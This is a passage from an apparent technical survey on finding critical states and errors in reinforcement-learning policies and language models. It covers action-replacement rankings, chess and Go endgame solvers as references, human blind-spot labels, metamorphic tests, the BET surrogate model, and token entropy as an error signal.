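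The researchers tested this on a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. They compared the states the detector flagged with those people had marked as critical, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged states that were marked with the share of marked states that were flagged. It was 80%, compared with 69% when the detector only had to preserve the prediction. The detector also gave more weight to opening a door with the key in hand than without it (81 against 67 on a scale of 100).

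However, a frame can reveal the outcome even when the choice of action doesn't matter. In Pong, once the ball has passed the paddle, the frame perfectly predicts that the point is lost, but no action can change that. The detector's objective favors flagging such frames.

An attack test partly addresses this concern, because disturbing the policy's actions in a lost state does no harm. Disturbing the actions in the 30 highest-scoring frames of a Pong game lowered the policy's win rate by 78 points, so the action must matter in at least some of those frames. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported a 65-point drop for their earlier method, EDGE, even though it also uses the recorded actions and the policy's parameters. The two methods were not tested side by side.

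When trained on recordings from one policy, the detector did much worse on other policies. Attacks guided by it lowered their win rates by only 31 to 40 points, while attacking 30 frames chosen at random lowered them by 50 to 63. Training on recordings from several policies raised the drop to between 76 and 86 points, so a detector meant for reuse needs varied training recordings.

The paper also used the detector to decide how far ahead a learner should look, much as Spielberg and Azaria did. In the video game Seaquest, this raised the average return from 1,987 to 4,147. But choosing the distance at random raised the return to 3,250, so more than half of the gain came just from varying the distance.

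### Replacing the policy's action

With a simulator, we can replace the policy's action with another and see what happens. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action. They run the policy many times and, in each run, substitute the default in a random selection of states, usually about 20%. A run passes if it meets a condition such as reaching a given score. If runs tend to fail when they use the default in a state, the policy's decision in that state is important.

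They turn these results into a ranking with formulas from software debugging, which treat a line of code as suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. One of the formulas, called Tarantula, becomes

score(s) = F / (F + P)

where F is the fraction of failing runs that used the default in s, and P is the same fraction for passing runs. Suppose that 500 runs fail and 500 pass, and that 160 of the failing runs and 40 of the passing ones used the default in s. Then F is 0.32, P is 0.08 and the score is 0.8. A state where the default does no harm scores about 0.5. (Taken literally, the paper's definitions count the runs in which the policy *kept* its action, which would turn the ranking upside down. The explanation and the results fit the version given here.)

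The formula is used in debugging to find faults, but here it finds decisions that are worth keeping. If the robot always took a wrong action at the door, the default would do no worse, so the door would get an ordinary score no matter how much a correct action would have helped.

Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings by keeping the policy's actions only in the top-ranked states and using the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, they had to keep the policy's actions in 31% of states to recover 90% of its performance, compared with 65% of states under a random ranking. In Breakout, they had to keep them in only 10% of states.

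These percentages make policies look simpler than they are, because the restored states can be the ones a policy visits most. The simplified Breakout policy still used the original policy's action on 54% of its steps. The simplified policies reached the 90% mark in 17 of the 23 Atari games tested, but in 13 of those 17 they used the original policy's action on more than 80% of their steps. The method failed in the other six games, partly because the simplified policies entered states that the ranking hadn't covered. In Boxing, about three-quarters of the states they visited were new.

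The choice of default matters too. If the default is to repeat the previous action, the important states in a grid maze are the corners, because repeating is already correct on the straights. When Pouget and colleagues also tried random actions as the default, the share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 42% to 96% in Pong and from 22% to 61% in CartPole, though they judged that the change had no effect on their conclusions.

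One of their smaller experiments bears on the difference between criticality and error. They compared a good CartPole policy, which averaged the maximum reward of 200, with a weak one that averaged 97 because they had stopped its training early. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of states overall, and in 80% of the states that ranked in the top 10% by importance for the good policy. So the weak policy had mostly learned what to do in the most important states. A disagreement isn't always an error, and this is one simple task with two actions, but the result fits the expectation that training first corrects the errors that lose the most reward.

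McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the debugging formulas with a direct comparison. They take the expected return after the policy's chosen action and subtract the expected return after a random action, with the policy in control at every other step. At the robot's door, this gives 0.30 when the robot chooses correctly, the same as best minus average. When it chooses wrongly, the score is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. A negative score therefore indicates an error, but an error scores below zero only if it is worse than acting at random. On twenty small grid tasks with pools of lava, the ranking performed about as well as that of Pouget and colleagues.

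*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network that, at each step, either keeps the policy's action or replaces it with a random one. According to *RICE* (2024), which builds on this method, training minimises |η(π) − η(π̄)|, where η(π) is the expected return of the original policy and η(π̄) is the expected return with the replacements. The difference would also be zero if the network never replaced an action, so training needs some incentive to replace actions as well. The critical steps are those where the network keeps the policy's action. Because the network randomises many steps of the same run, it can account for random actions that are harmless one at a time but damaging together.

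Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask identifies important steps more faithfully than earlier methods. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the idea to several agents acting together, lists two drawbacks of StateMask: the amount of computation it needs and its limited exploration. Like the other replacement methods, StateMask needs an environment where random actions do no real damage.

### What people can tell from critical states

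Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing a policy's critical states helps people decide when to trust it. Their first study used Pong and 72 participants recruited online, divided among six conditions. Participants in five of the conditions saw a set of supposedly critical states and the policy's actions in them. The researchers had constructed these sets by hand:

- a correct set
- a set with an important state missing
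- a set with a clearly unimportant state added
- a set with a slightly less clear-cut unimportant state added
- a set with a wrong action in an important state.

In the sixth condition, participants learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then said whether they would take control from the policy in each of six test situations.

Participants who saw a set with a wrong action trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than those who saw the correct set (all p < 0.0001). They also took control more often in two of the test situations (p < 0.01 and p = 0.05). A missing or unnecessary state did not significantly lower any of the three ratings. Participants who saw those sets tended to take control more often in the two truly critical situations, but not significantly (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who saw the correct set still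 took control in a critical situation similar to one they had just watched the policy handle properly.

The second study used two trained driving policies and 60 participants. The better policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once per 640. This difference was small, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled. Each participant was shown either ten critical states, ten random states or a one-minute recording of both policies. To avoid showing ten near-identical scenes, the researchers sorted the most critical 10% of states into ten groups and showed the top state from each.

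People who saw critical states tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant. They agreed significantly more with the better policy's set of critical states (p = 0.01). The clearest result was that, in the test situations, they chose to take control from the weaker policy significantly more often than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither the people who saw random states nor those who watched the recording made this distinction. Those who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control overall.

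The critical states helped people tell the two policies apart, mostly without showing them any errors. In at least two of the weaker policy's critical states, the choice of action hardly mattered, and its critical states came from simpler traffic on average. Both are signs that a policy has learned less, but neither shows where it will crash. People immediately noticed a wrong action when a set contained one, as in the Pong study. But if the policy had failed to identify a state as important, the only clue was that state's absence from the list, which had no significant effect on how much people trusted the policy.

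## How to find errors by comparing the policy with a better one

The car that never learned to stop at red lights can't detect this mistake from its own values, but anyone who knows the traffic rules would spot it at once. The most direct way to find a policy's errors is to check its actions against a better judge, in four steps:

1. Run the policy and sample states from its runs.
2. In each sampled state, get the values of the actions from a reference, or at least a better action.
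3. Label the policy's action an error if it costs more than the tolerance.
4. Train a model on the labelled states to predict errors in states that nobody has checked.

Because the sample comes from the policy's own runs, the share of errors in it estimates how often the policy errs in use. With a hundred labelled visits to the narrow door, the estimate would be within about eight percentage points of the delivery robot's true error rate there, which is 20%. Estimating the rate of errors as rare as those at the stair edge takes a much larger sample.

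### Exact solutions in chess and Go

An endgame tablebase lists the result under perfect play, and the moves that achieve it, for every chess position with few enough pieces (currently up to seven). *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to study human mistakes because chess engines, though strong, usually can't guarantee that a move is right.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) did the same for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces DeepMind's AlphaZero for chess. Leela's neural network has a policy output, which gives each move a probability, and a value output, which predicts the result. In normal play, a tree search uses both to explore continuations, one "simulation" at a time. The researchers tested the move with the highest policy probability, without search, and then the move Leela chose after 400,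 800 and 1,600 simulations.

The test used 20.7 million positions from nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces, and included only critical positions, meaning those where the best and worst moves lead to different results. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that only delayed a win counted as correct. In the master's thesis behind the paper, Haque (2021) added a random sample of about 830,000 positions with five pieces.

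| Simulations per move | Errors, three pieces | Errors, four pieces | Errors, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 0.009% | 0.231% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

In positions with four pieces, searching with 1,600 simulations cut the strong network's mistakes from 47,581 to 89. A version of the network from very early in training erred in 10% of these positions without search and in 0.83% with 400 simulations, which was still higher than the strong network's error rate without search.

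These percentages count every position once, however often it comes up in games, so they measure how much of the endgame Leela plays correctly, but not how often it makes mistakes in play.

Haque also sorted the positions by the number of moves to checkmate. The network alone erred more often at distances with few positions, even when the checkmate was close. It may have trained less on these positions, although Haque did not count how often they appeared in the training games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) tested a similar idea in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. AlphaZero's value estimates generalised poorly to positions it had seldom or never visited. In many positions, though, its policy picked the winning move while its value output wrongly predicted a loss.

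The fourth step of the procedure needs features that distinguish the states where the policy errs. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) found one for Stockfish, another leading chess program, in winning positions with a king, queen and rook against a king and pawn. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions where Stockfish erred without search, compared with 58% of those where it didn't. By these figures, Stockfish was about five times as likely to err when the pawn was under attack than when it wasn't, though it still erred in fewer than one such position in 200. For Leela in the same endgame, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction (51% compared with 58%), so a model of one policy's errors may not apply to another.

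Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, ran a similar test in Go. Their exact solver handles endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate areas. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, found a correct move in 58% of 22 hard puzzles without search and in 74% with a search of 100 visits. On 126 mostly easier positions, it scored 94% without search and 98% with it. But when it played matches against the solver from the easier positions, it kept the win only 91% of the time, even with 500 visits per move. A match takes several moves, and one error is enough to lose a game that KataGo was winning by half a point.

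A stricter standard can count moves as errors even when they preserve the best achievable result. In 345 positions from the same study, the solver could identify the moves with the greatest "incentive", a measure of how much a move improves the position. KataGo's strong network, without search, chose a move that was optimal for the final result in all 345, but it chose one with the greatest incentive in only 73%. Accepting only the greatest-incentive moves would therefore give the network an error rate of 27%.

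### A deeper search or another policy as the reference

Most tasks have no exact solver, so engineers often compare the policy with a version of itself that uses more computation. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero plays tic-tac-toe perfectly with search and considerably worse without it. Comparing the policy with its own search would also work well for Leela's four-piece endgames, where the search is almost always right.

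Haque found that when the search was wrong, the network was usually wrong too. The network's preferences guide the search, so the two tend to make the same mistakes, and comparing them doesn't reveal an error when both choose the same bad move.

*Chess AI* (2021) gives an extreme example, a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela failed to find after searching 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5% came after one capture and only 7.4% after the check that begins the forced mate. The network had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%. The mating sequence also includes a sacrifice, which looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate.

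*Impartial Games* (2022) describes a similar failure and notes that alpha-beta search, the method conventional chess engines use, would typically find such a checkmate almost instantly. A reference that works differently from the policy is therefore useful, even if it is weaker overall.

A deeper search can also replace a good move with a bad one. In one five-piece position, Leela's network chose a winning rook move, and the search selected the same move for the first 36 simulations. From then until it had run 80,187 simulations, it selected moves that only draw. An engineer who checked the network's move with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations would have got consistent but wrong answers. When Husna and Müller raised KataGo's search from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

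The reference policy only needs to be better from some states. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026) compares a policy with versions saved during its own training. If an earlier version does better from some state, the current policy must be making an error there or later in the run. This comparison takes little work and can reveal skills that the policy has lost during training.

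### Human labels and states that look the same

People can give feedback on a policy by demonstrating the task or by watching the policy and correcting it. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) compared these kinds of feedback as ways of finding blind spots, which are states where a policy errs unexpectedly because its training environment differed from the real world.

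Their example is a car trained in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it has no way to represent an ambulance, so a street with an ambulance and the same street without one look identical to it. The car should pull over in one case and drive on in the other, but it has to do the same thing in both. Formally, a state s, as the policy sees it, is a blind spot if at least one real state x looks like s to the policy and

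V*(x) − Q*(x, π(s)) ≥ δ

where π(s) is the policy's action and δ is the tolerance. More training on the same inputs can't solve the problem, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues aimed to predict the blind spots and have the policy ask for help there.

A policy may err only rarely in a blind spot. If one in ten thousand streets that look alike to the car contains an ambulance, the car errs once in ten thousand visits, but the state the car perceives is still a blind spot.

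Human labels for blind spots are noisy in two ways. First, the expert can see an ambulance that the car can't, so the expert may give different labels to situations that the car sees as the same state. A single "unacceptable" label proves that the state is a blind spot, but it can still be one after any number of "acceptable" labels. If an ambulance is present on 5% of visits, ten visits in a row will include none about 60% of the time. Second, demonstrations show what the expert did, not whether the policy's action would also have been acceptable when it differs.

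The researchers combined the labels with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which first averages each state's labels to get a provisional answer about whether it is a blind spot. From these answers, the algorithm estimates how often blind spots get "acceptable" labels and how often safe states get "unacceptable" ones. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. When the expert had judged the policy's actions directly, the researchers fixed the rate of "unacceptable" labels for safe states at zero.

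They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict blind spots in states without labels. Blind spots are rare, and a classifier can score well by never predicting one, so the researchers repeated the blind-spot examples until the two classes were equally common. This distorts the predicted probabilities, so they held back 30% of the data for calibration and chose the cut-off that made the predicted share of blind spots match the share in the training data.

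They tested the method on two simple games with a simulated expert. In Catcher, a paddle moves under falling fruit. In the "real" version, some fruit is bad, but the policy can't see which. It loses 100 points for being directly under bad fruit. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted actions with smaller losses. The scores below are F1 scores (1 is perfect) for states in Catcher that the experts had not labelled.

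| Source of the labels | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the policy's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| The expert's own action in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations, with a verdict on each mismatch | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Corrections while the policy acts | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Random states gave the best labels, but no real person would give feedback that way. Demonstrations did badly because a good player moves away from bad fruit, so the labels contain little information about the states close to it, which is where the policy goes. A lenient expert who corrects the policy lets it get close before stepping in, so the labels cover those states. Corrections lost this advantage when the expert was strict, because a strict expert steps in at the first departure from the best action and keeps the policy on the expert's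 own route.

In the other game, a version of FlappyBird, the bird should fly low near copper pipes, but the policy can't tell copper from steel. With the lenient expert, the policy averaged −316 points if it never asked for help and 13 if it always did. With the model trained on corrections, it asked 14% of the time and scored −125, which closes about 58% of the gap between those two scores. With the model trained on demonstrations alone, it asked 23% of the time and scored −186.

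Adding verdicts on the mismatches made the result much worse. The policy then got help only 5% of the time and scored −373, lower than with no help at all. The verdicts correctly treated the early mismatches as harmless, since flying a little higher than the expert does no harm there. But those false alarms had been getting the policy help, and without it the policy flew on into dangerous states that no demonstration had covered.

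The method assumes that blind spots are linked to something the policy can see. This holds in Catcher, because bad fruit falls only on the right-hand side of the screen. If ambulances looked like ordinary vans in the car's inputs and were equally likely on every street, no model could predict them from those inputs. Human labels would probably be noisier than the simulated expert's, because the expert judged every action from learned values, while people have lapses of attention.

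### Tests that need no known best action

Sometimes nobody knows the best action, but one situation is clearly easier than another. Software testers use such comparisons when they can't specify a program's correct output, a method called metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, includes metamorphic testing for this reason.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, applied the idea to policies. Take a state s and make it easier, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way, to get a state t. If the policy does worse from t than from s, then

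V*(t) ≥ V*(s) ≥ V^π(s) > V^π(t)

The first inequality holds because t is easier, and the second because no policy does better than the best one. The policy therefore falls short of what is possible from t, and we know this without knowing V* or any correct action. If the delivery robot broke down more often at a widened door than at the original one, it would have to be making an error at the widened door or later. (In a task with chance events, this means comparing averages over enough runs.)

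Eniser and colleagues designed the easier states by hand for three Atari-like games. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, 2023) showed how to generate the comparisons automatically for planning problems. Neither version detects a policy that is equally bad in both states, so a robot that hits the frame of every door would pass.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applied related checks to Leela's evaluations of 400,000 chess positions. For example, a position and its mirror image should get the same evaluation. If they don't, at least one of the evaluations is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one, or whether Leela would play a bad move.

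The relaxation test also doesn't locate the error. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) calls a state a "bug" if some other policy would do better from it. The policy's action in that state may still be perfect, and the error may come much later. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, because a better driver would have avoided the crash from there too.

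Jain and colleagues therefore define a "fault" as a decision made when some policy could still guarantee safety, after which the environment may put the agent in a state where no policy can. To find faults, they take a run that ended in an unsafe state and work backwards, checking at each state whether any policy could still guarantee safety. Proving a fault usually takes more computation than proving a bug, because a bug requires finding only one safe alternative policy, while a fault requires showing that no safe policy is left after the decision.

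This is more practical than measuring every action against optimal play, because safety doesn't depend on how well the policy otherwise performs. Checking safety was often quick in the experiments. But faults are judged by the worst case, so an action counts as one even if the dangerous outcome has a probability of one in a million. The expected loss from such an action may be below any reasonable tolerance.

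### Looking at the wrong object or choosing the wrong action

A policy that loses a ball in Breakout may have paid no attention to the ball, or it may have tracked the ball and moved the paddle badly. Labeling the loss as an error doesn't show which of these happened. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two causes by using human attention as the reference.

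To map a policy's attention, the researchers blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's internal output changed. They mapped human attention with a model trained on expert players' eye movements. Recorded eye movements alone wouldn't have been enough, because the policies get into trouble in states that experts rarely reach. For each of five Atari games, the researchers compared the two maps in 100 frames from just before the policy lost a life and in 100 ordinary frames.

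In Montezuma's Revenge, the policies' attention was less like the human model's before they lost a life than in ordinary frames. In one example, the policy ignored an enemy that the human model focused on. Guo and colleagues call this "bad perception". In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, attention was more human-like before the policies lost a life, which they interpret as "bad policy": the policy attended to the right objects but chose the wrong action. Breakout provided examples of both, including one where the policy attended to a ball it could still have saved, but missed it.

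The evidence for bad policy is weaker than it looks. Almost any observer will attend to a ghost that is about to catch Ms. Pac-Man, so danger alone could make the maps more similar. The frame just before a lost life may also come too late to show the error. The policy may have failed to attend to the ghost several steps earlier, when Ms. Pac-Man could still have escaped, and attended to it only once escape was impossible.

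Guo and colleagues themselves warn that attention maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, and recommend testing an explanation by changing the game state. For example, if a policy loses a life because it ignores an enemy, removing the enemy should not change the policy's choice of action.

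## How to estimate errors from the policy's behaviour alone

Engineers often have no solver, stronger policy or patient expert to compare a policy with, and may have only recordings of the states it visited and the actions it took. These recordings show where the policy acts inconsistently and which states it has rarely visited. Several methods treat both as signs of likely errors, though neither proves that an action was wrong.

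### Representative states and the distance from them

Liu and colleagues build BET, their readable copy or "surrogate model" of a policy, from states and actions alone, so the method works even if the policy's network and action values are inaccessible. Its premise is that a policy errs less in regions where it always does the same thing. The method has five steps:

1. Record the policy over many runs and pool all the pairs of state and action.
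2. Group the states by the action the policy took.
3. Cluster the states within each group and take the centre of each cluster as a representative state, or "Bone".
4. Send each recorded state down the branch for the action whose Bones are closest to it on average.
5. Repeat the grouping and clustering inside each branch until only one action is left there.

This produces a tree in which every branch stands for an action. To predict what the policy will do in a new state, BET converts the distance d from the state to each Bone into a similarity, using a Gaussian kernel:

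similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The kernel width σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. BET then adds up the similarities to each action's Bones, giving a total S(a), and calculates

P(a | s) = exp(S(a)) / Σ_b exp(S(b))

States far from the Bones count as error-prone. Here are three states in an invented case with two actions, one Bone for each, and σ = 1:

| Distance to Bone A | Distance to Bone B | Similarities | Probabilities of A and B |
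|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 and 0.14 | 0.68 and 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | almost 0 for both | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The state at distance 1.2 from both Bones lies on the boundary between two familiar regions, while the state at distance 5 is unlike anything in the recordings. Both states have the same action probabilities, but an engineer would want to know which action is right in the first and would want more training data for the second. Reporting the distance to the nearest Bone alongside the probabilities would distinguish the two states.

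The probabilities also have a ceiling that doesn't depend on the policy. With two actions and one Bone each, a state exactly on Bone A and infinitely far from Bone B still gets a probability of only 0.73 for A. The probabilities are useful for ranking actions, but 0.73 doesn't mean that the policy would choose differently a quarter of the time.

Choosing a branch by average distance can also go wrong. Suppose a car brakes both at red lights and for pedestrians, so that braking has two Bones 10 units apart, while both Bones for accelerating are 4 units from the red-light one. A state exactly on the red-light Bone is then 5 units from braking on average and 4 from accelerating. The published branching rule would send it to "accelerate", while the similarity formula would strongly favour "brake". The whole method also depends on how distance is measured, since switching one input from metres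 to centimetres can change which states are neighbours.

### What BET's results measure

Liu and colleagues let BET and seven other surrogate models play in place of the policies they had copied, and averaged the results over 200 games. The other models included standard decision trees and methods designed for copying policies.

| Task | Original policy | Best of the seven others | BET |
|---|---|---|---|
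| Predator-Prey (reward) | −70.23 | −68.56 | −70.30 |
| Flappy Bird (reward) | 24.79 | 24.77 | 24.46 |
| Lunar Lander (reward) | 283.33 | 269.22 | 282.63 |
| StarCraft II, "3m" (win rate) | 94.2% | 81.5% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, "2s_vs_1sc" (win rate) | 95.3% | 83.9% | 94.0% |

BET did best on the three harder tasks. Two of the decision trees scored below −300 in Lunar Lander, so that policy is hard to copy well. BET also had the highest fidelity on every task, meaning it chose the same action as the original policy most often. But a perfect copy repeats every mistake of the original, so neither result is evidence about where the original errs.

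Liu and colleagues illustrate BET on Moons, an artificial dataset with three classes of 100 points each in a plane. They coloured the areas that BET classifies as error-prone, which lie mostly along the boundaries between classes. The formula should produce this pattern, but Moons contains no trained policy, so the coloured areas can't be checked against a policy's actual errors.

The other illustration comes from the "2s_vs_1sc" task in the strategy game StarCraft II, where two mobile units called stalkers fight a stronger stationary enemy and have to take turns absorbing damage. The Bones showed four patterns of behaviour: advancing, surrounding the enemy, attacking, and hitting and running. BET rated advancing as an easy decision and the choice between attacking and retreating as the most error-prone. This makes sense to a human player, since a stalker should retreat when its health is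 low. Liu and colleagues also used the Bones to calculate a small change to the state that would make the policy stop attacking. The change shows that the policy was close to choosing another action, but that action might have been better.

None of these results tests whether the policy errs more often in the flagged states than in the others. In a task with an exact solver, such as the chess endgames, this would be straightforward to test by flagging positions with BET, labelling the policy's errors with the tablebase, and comparing the error rates of flagged and unflagged positions.

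### Policies that are consistently wrong

BET's premise can fail when a policy makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose the delivery robot always turns left at the narrow door and hits the frame. All its recorded door states belong to the same action group and form a tight cluster, so BET places a Bone in the middle of the cluster. The door then looks like one of the safest places on the route.

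The premise also leads BET to flag harmless variation as error. In the corridor, the robot's nearly harmless wrong actions put very similar states into all four action groups. BET would find four sets of Bones in nearly the same place and label the corridor error-prone.

Consistency does carry some information. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran language-model agents ten times on each of 200 questions that require looking up facts, using four models and 8,000 runs in total. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions on a question, its answers were right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more. The difference remained after controlling for the difficulty of the question. Still, 13–18% of the answers were wrong where the agent had hardly varied its approach, and repeating the run would not expose most of those. (These are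 wrong final answers, so they don't show which step was the error.)

Agents that act on a false belief without any sign of doubt seem to be common. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask for missing information, calls this "confident failure" and places most frontier agents in that category. It also reports that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask.

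### Why people read entropy in opposite directions

If the policy's action probabilities are available, their entropy in a state measures how much the policy wavers there more directly than clusters of past actions do. For the delivery robot, the entropy is 0.009 at the stair edge, 0.72 at the door and 0.94 in the corridor. The probability of error rises in the same order, so high entropy looks like a good sign of error.

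Entropy helps estimate errors here because the robot's most likely action is always the right one. Entropy depends on how the probability is spread, but not on which action gets the most. Suppose the robot at the door gave 80% to one of the wrong actions and split the rest equally among the other three. The entropy would still be 0.72, but the probability of an error would be 93% instead of 20%.

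Huang and colleagues, on the other hand, used low entropy to find critical states, after training that rewards randomness. In the simplest version of such training, the ideal policy is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where α sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The last column below applies this formula to the robot with α = 0.1, using the action values under perfect play.

| State | Cost of an error | Entropy of the robot as it is | Entropy after ideal maximum-entropy training |
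|---|---|---|---|
| Stair edge | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Narrow door | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Parking | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| Corridor | 0.0005 | 0.94 | 1.39 |

After ideal training, entropy is lower in states where the choice matters more. The robot as currently trained has high entropy at the door, even though the choice matters there, because it hasn't fully learned what to do. High entropy can therefore mean either that the actions are equally good or that the policy hasn't learned which is better, and entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

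### High-entropy tokens in language models

Researchers studying language models have also interpreted high entropy as a sign that a choice matters. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The high-entropy tokens included words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction, so the researchers called them "forking tokens".

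They tested this idea by changing how randomly the model chose its tokens. Reducing the randomness at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than reducing it elsewhere. Increasing it worked much better at forking tokens than at the others, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

They then trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer, updating them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on every token, this raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 61.4% to 64.4% for one with 14 billion. Accuracy barely changed for one with 8 billion (53.7% and 54.2%). Training the smallest model on the other 80% of tokens made it substantially worse.

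This is good evidence that training gets most of its useful signal from high-entropy tokens, but weaker evidence that the outcome depends most on the choices made at those tokens. If a model picks a token with probability 0.999, it samples an alternative only about once in a thousand times, so training provides almost no information about the alternatives, even if one of them would ruin the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured how much training changed each token's probabilities in a small set of mathematics problems. The higher-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the change, but the paper also warns that "entropy alone cannot classify a regime", since low entropy can reflect either successful learning or a collapse in variety.

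Wang and colleagues' findings differ from those of Huang and colleagues largely because different things shaped the entropy. Huang and colleagues added a bonus for randomness, so the policy's entropy depended on where it could vary its actions without losing reward. Wang and colleagues used no such bonus, and their models had already learned the statistics of written language. In their 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the highest-entropy positions were the same after training as before. A word ending has low entropy because spelling determines it, whether or not a misspelling would affect the answer.

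Two replies question how many high-entropy tokens are real forks. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens, such as those that start a new approach. Most of these had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens, and many of the rest only varied the wording. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a high-entropy choice between "company" and "company's", which makes no difference to the answer. It proposes substituting another token, letting the model finish the text several times and checking whether the outcomes change. This measures criticality directly but takes much more computation.

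### Does entropy reveal the wrong step?

Entropy partly separates right answers from wrong ones. In *REWIND* (2026), the mean token entropy of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems was about twice that of right ones (0.371 against 0.177). Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746. AUROC, the usual summary of such a signal, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong case scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

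Finding the step that went wrong is harder. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) used solutions in which people had marked the first incorrect step. They calculated the average entropy of each step for five language models and checked whether a smaller drop in entropy from the previous step indicated a mistake. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53 for every model and dataset, which is close to chance. However, entropy fell further over the whole solution, on average, when the solution was correct than when it was incorrect.

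Entropy might do better in a different test, because this one measured the change in entropy rather than its level and had all five models score the same ready-made solutions. A model's entropy when it reads a mistake may differ from the entropy of the model that made it. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at a model's own solutions and found that unusually high peaks in entropy didn't reliably distinguish right solutions from wrong ones either, though it examined only individual examples.

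Other work is more optimistic about using entropy to find errors. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that failed solutions contain more high-entropy tokens than successful ones, while low-entropy tokens look nearly the same in both. *FoE* (2026) proposes a model in which new errors are most likely when entropy is high and changing rapidly. However, failed solutions could have a higher share of high-entropy tokens because the problems were harder or because the policy became uncertain after making a mistake, so the higher share doesn't show that those tokens were the mistakes.

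### Disagreement between policies and distance from training data

A policy can be confident in a state that its training hardly covered. One way to detect this is to train an ensemble of policies separately and measure how much their actions differ. The policies should agree in states where the training data determine the right action, but may differ where the data leave it open.

Another way is to measure the distance from the training data directly. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, did this for a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. They took the network's internal representation z of each situation and compared it with those of the training demonstrations, Z, using the same Gaussian kernel k as BET:

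u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here K contains the similarities between the demonstrations, and λ is a small constant that allows for noise. The score u is near 0 at a demonstration and near 1 far from all of them. It therefore separates the two states that BET's probabilities do not distinguish. If the two Bones are the only demonstrations and lie 2.4 apart, the state halfway between them scores about 0.55, and the state at distance 5 from both scores almost exactly 1.

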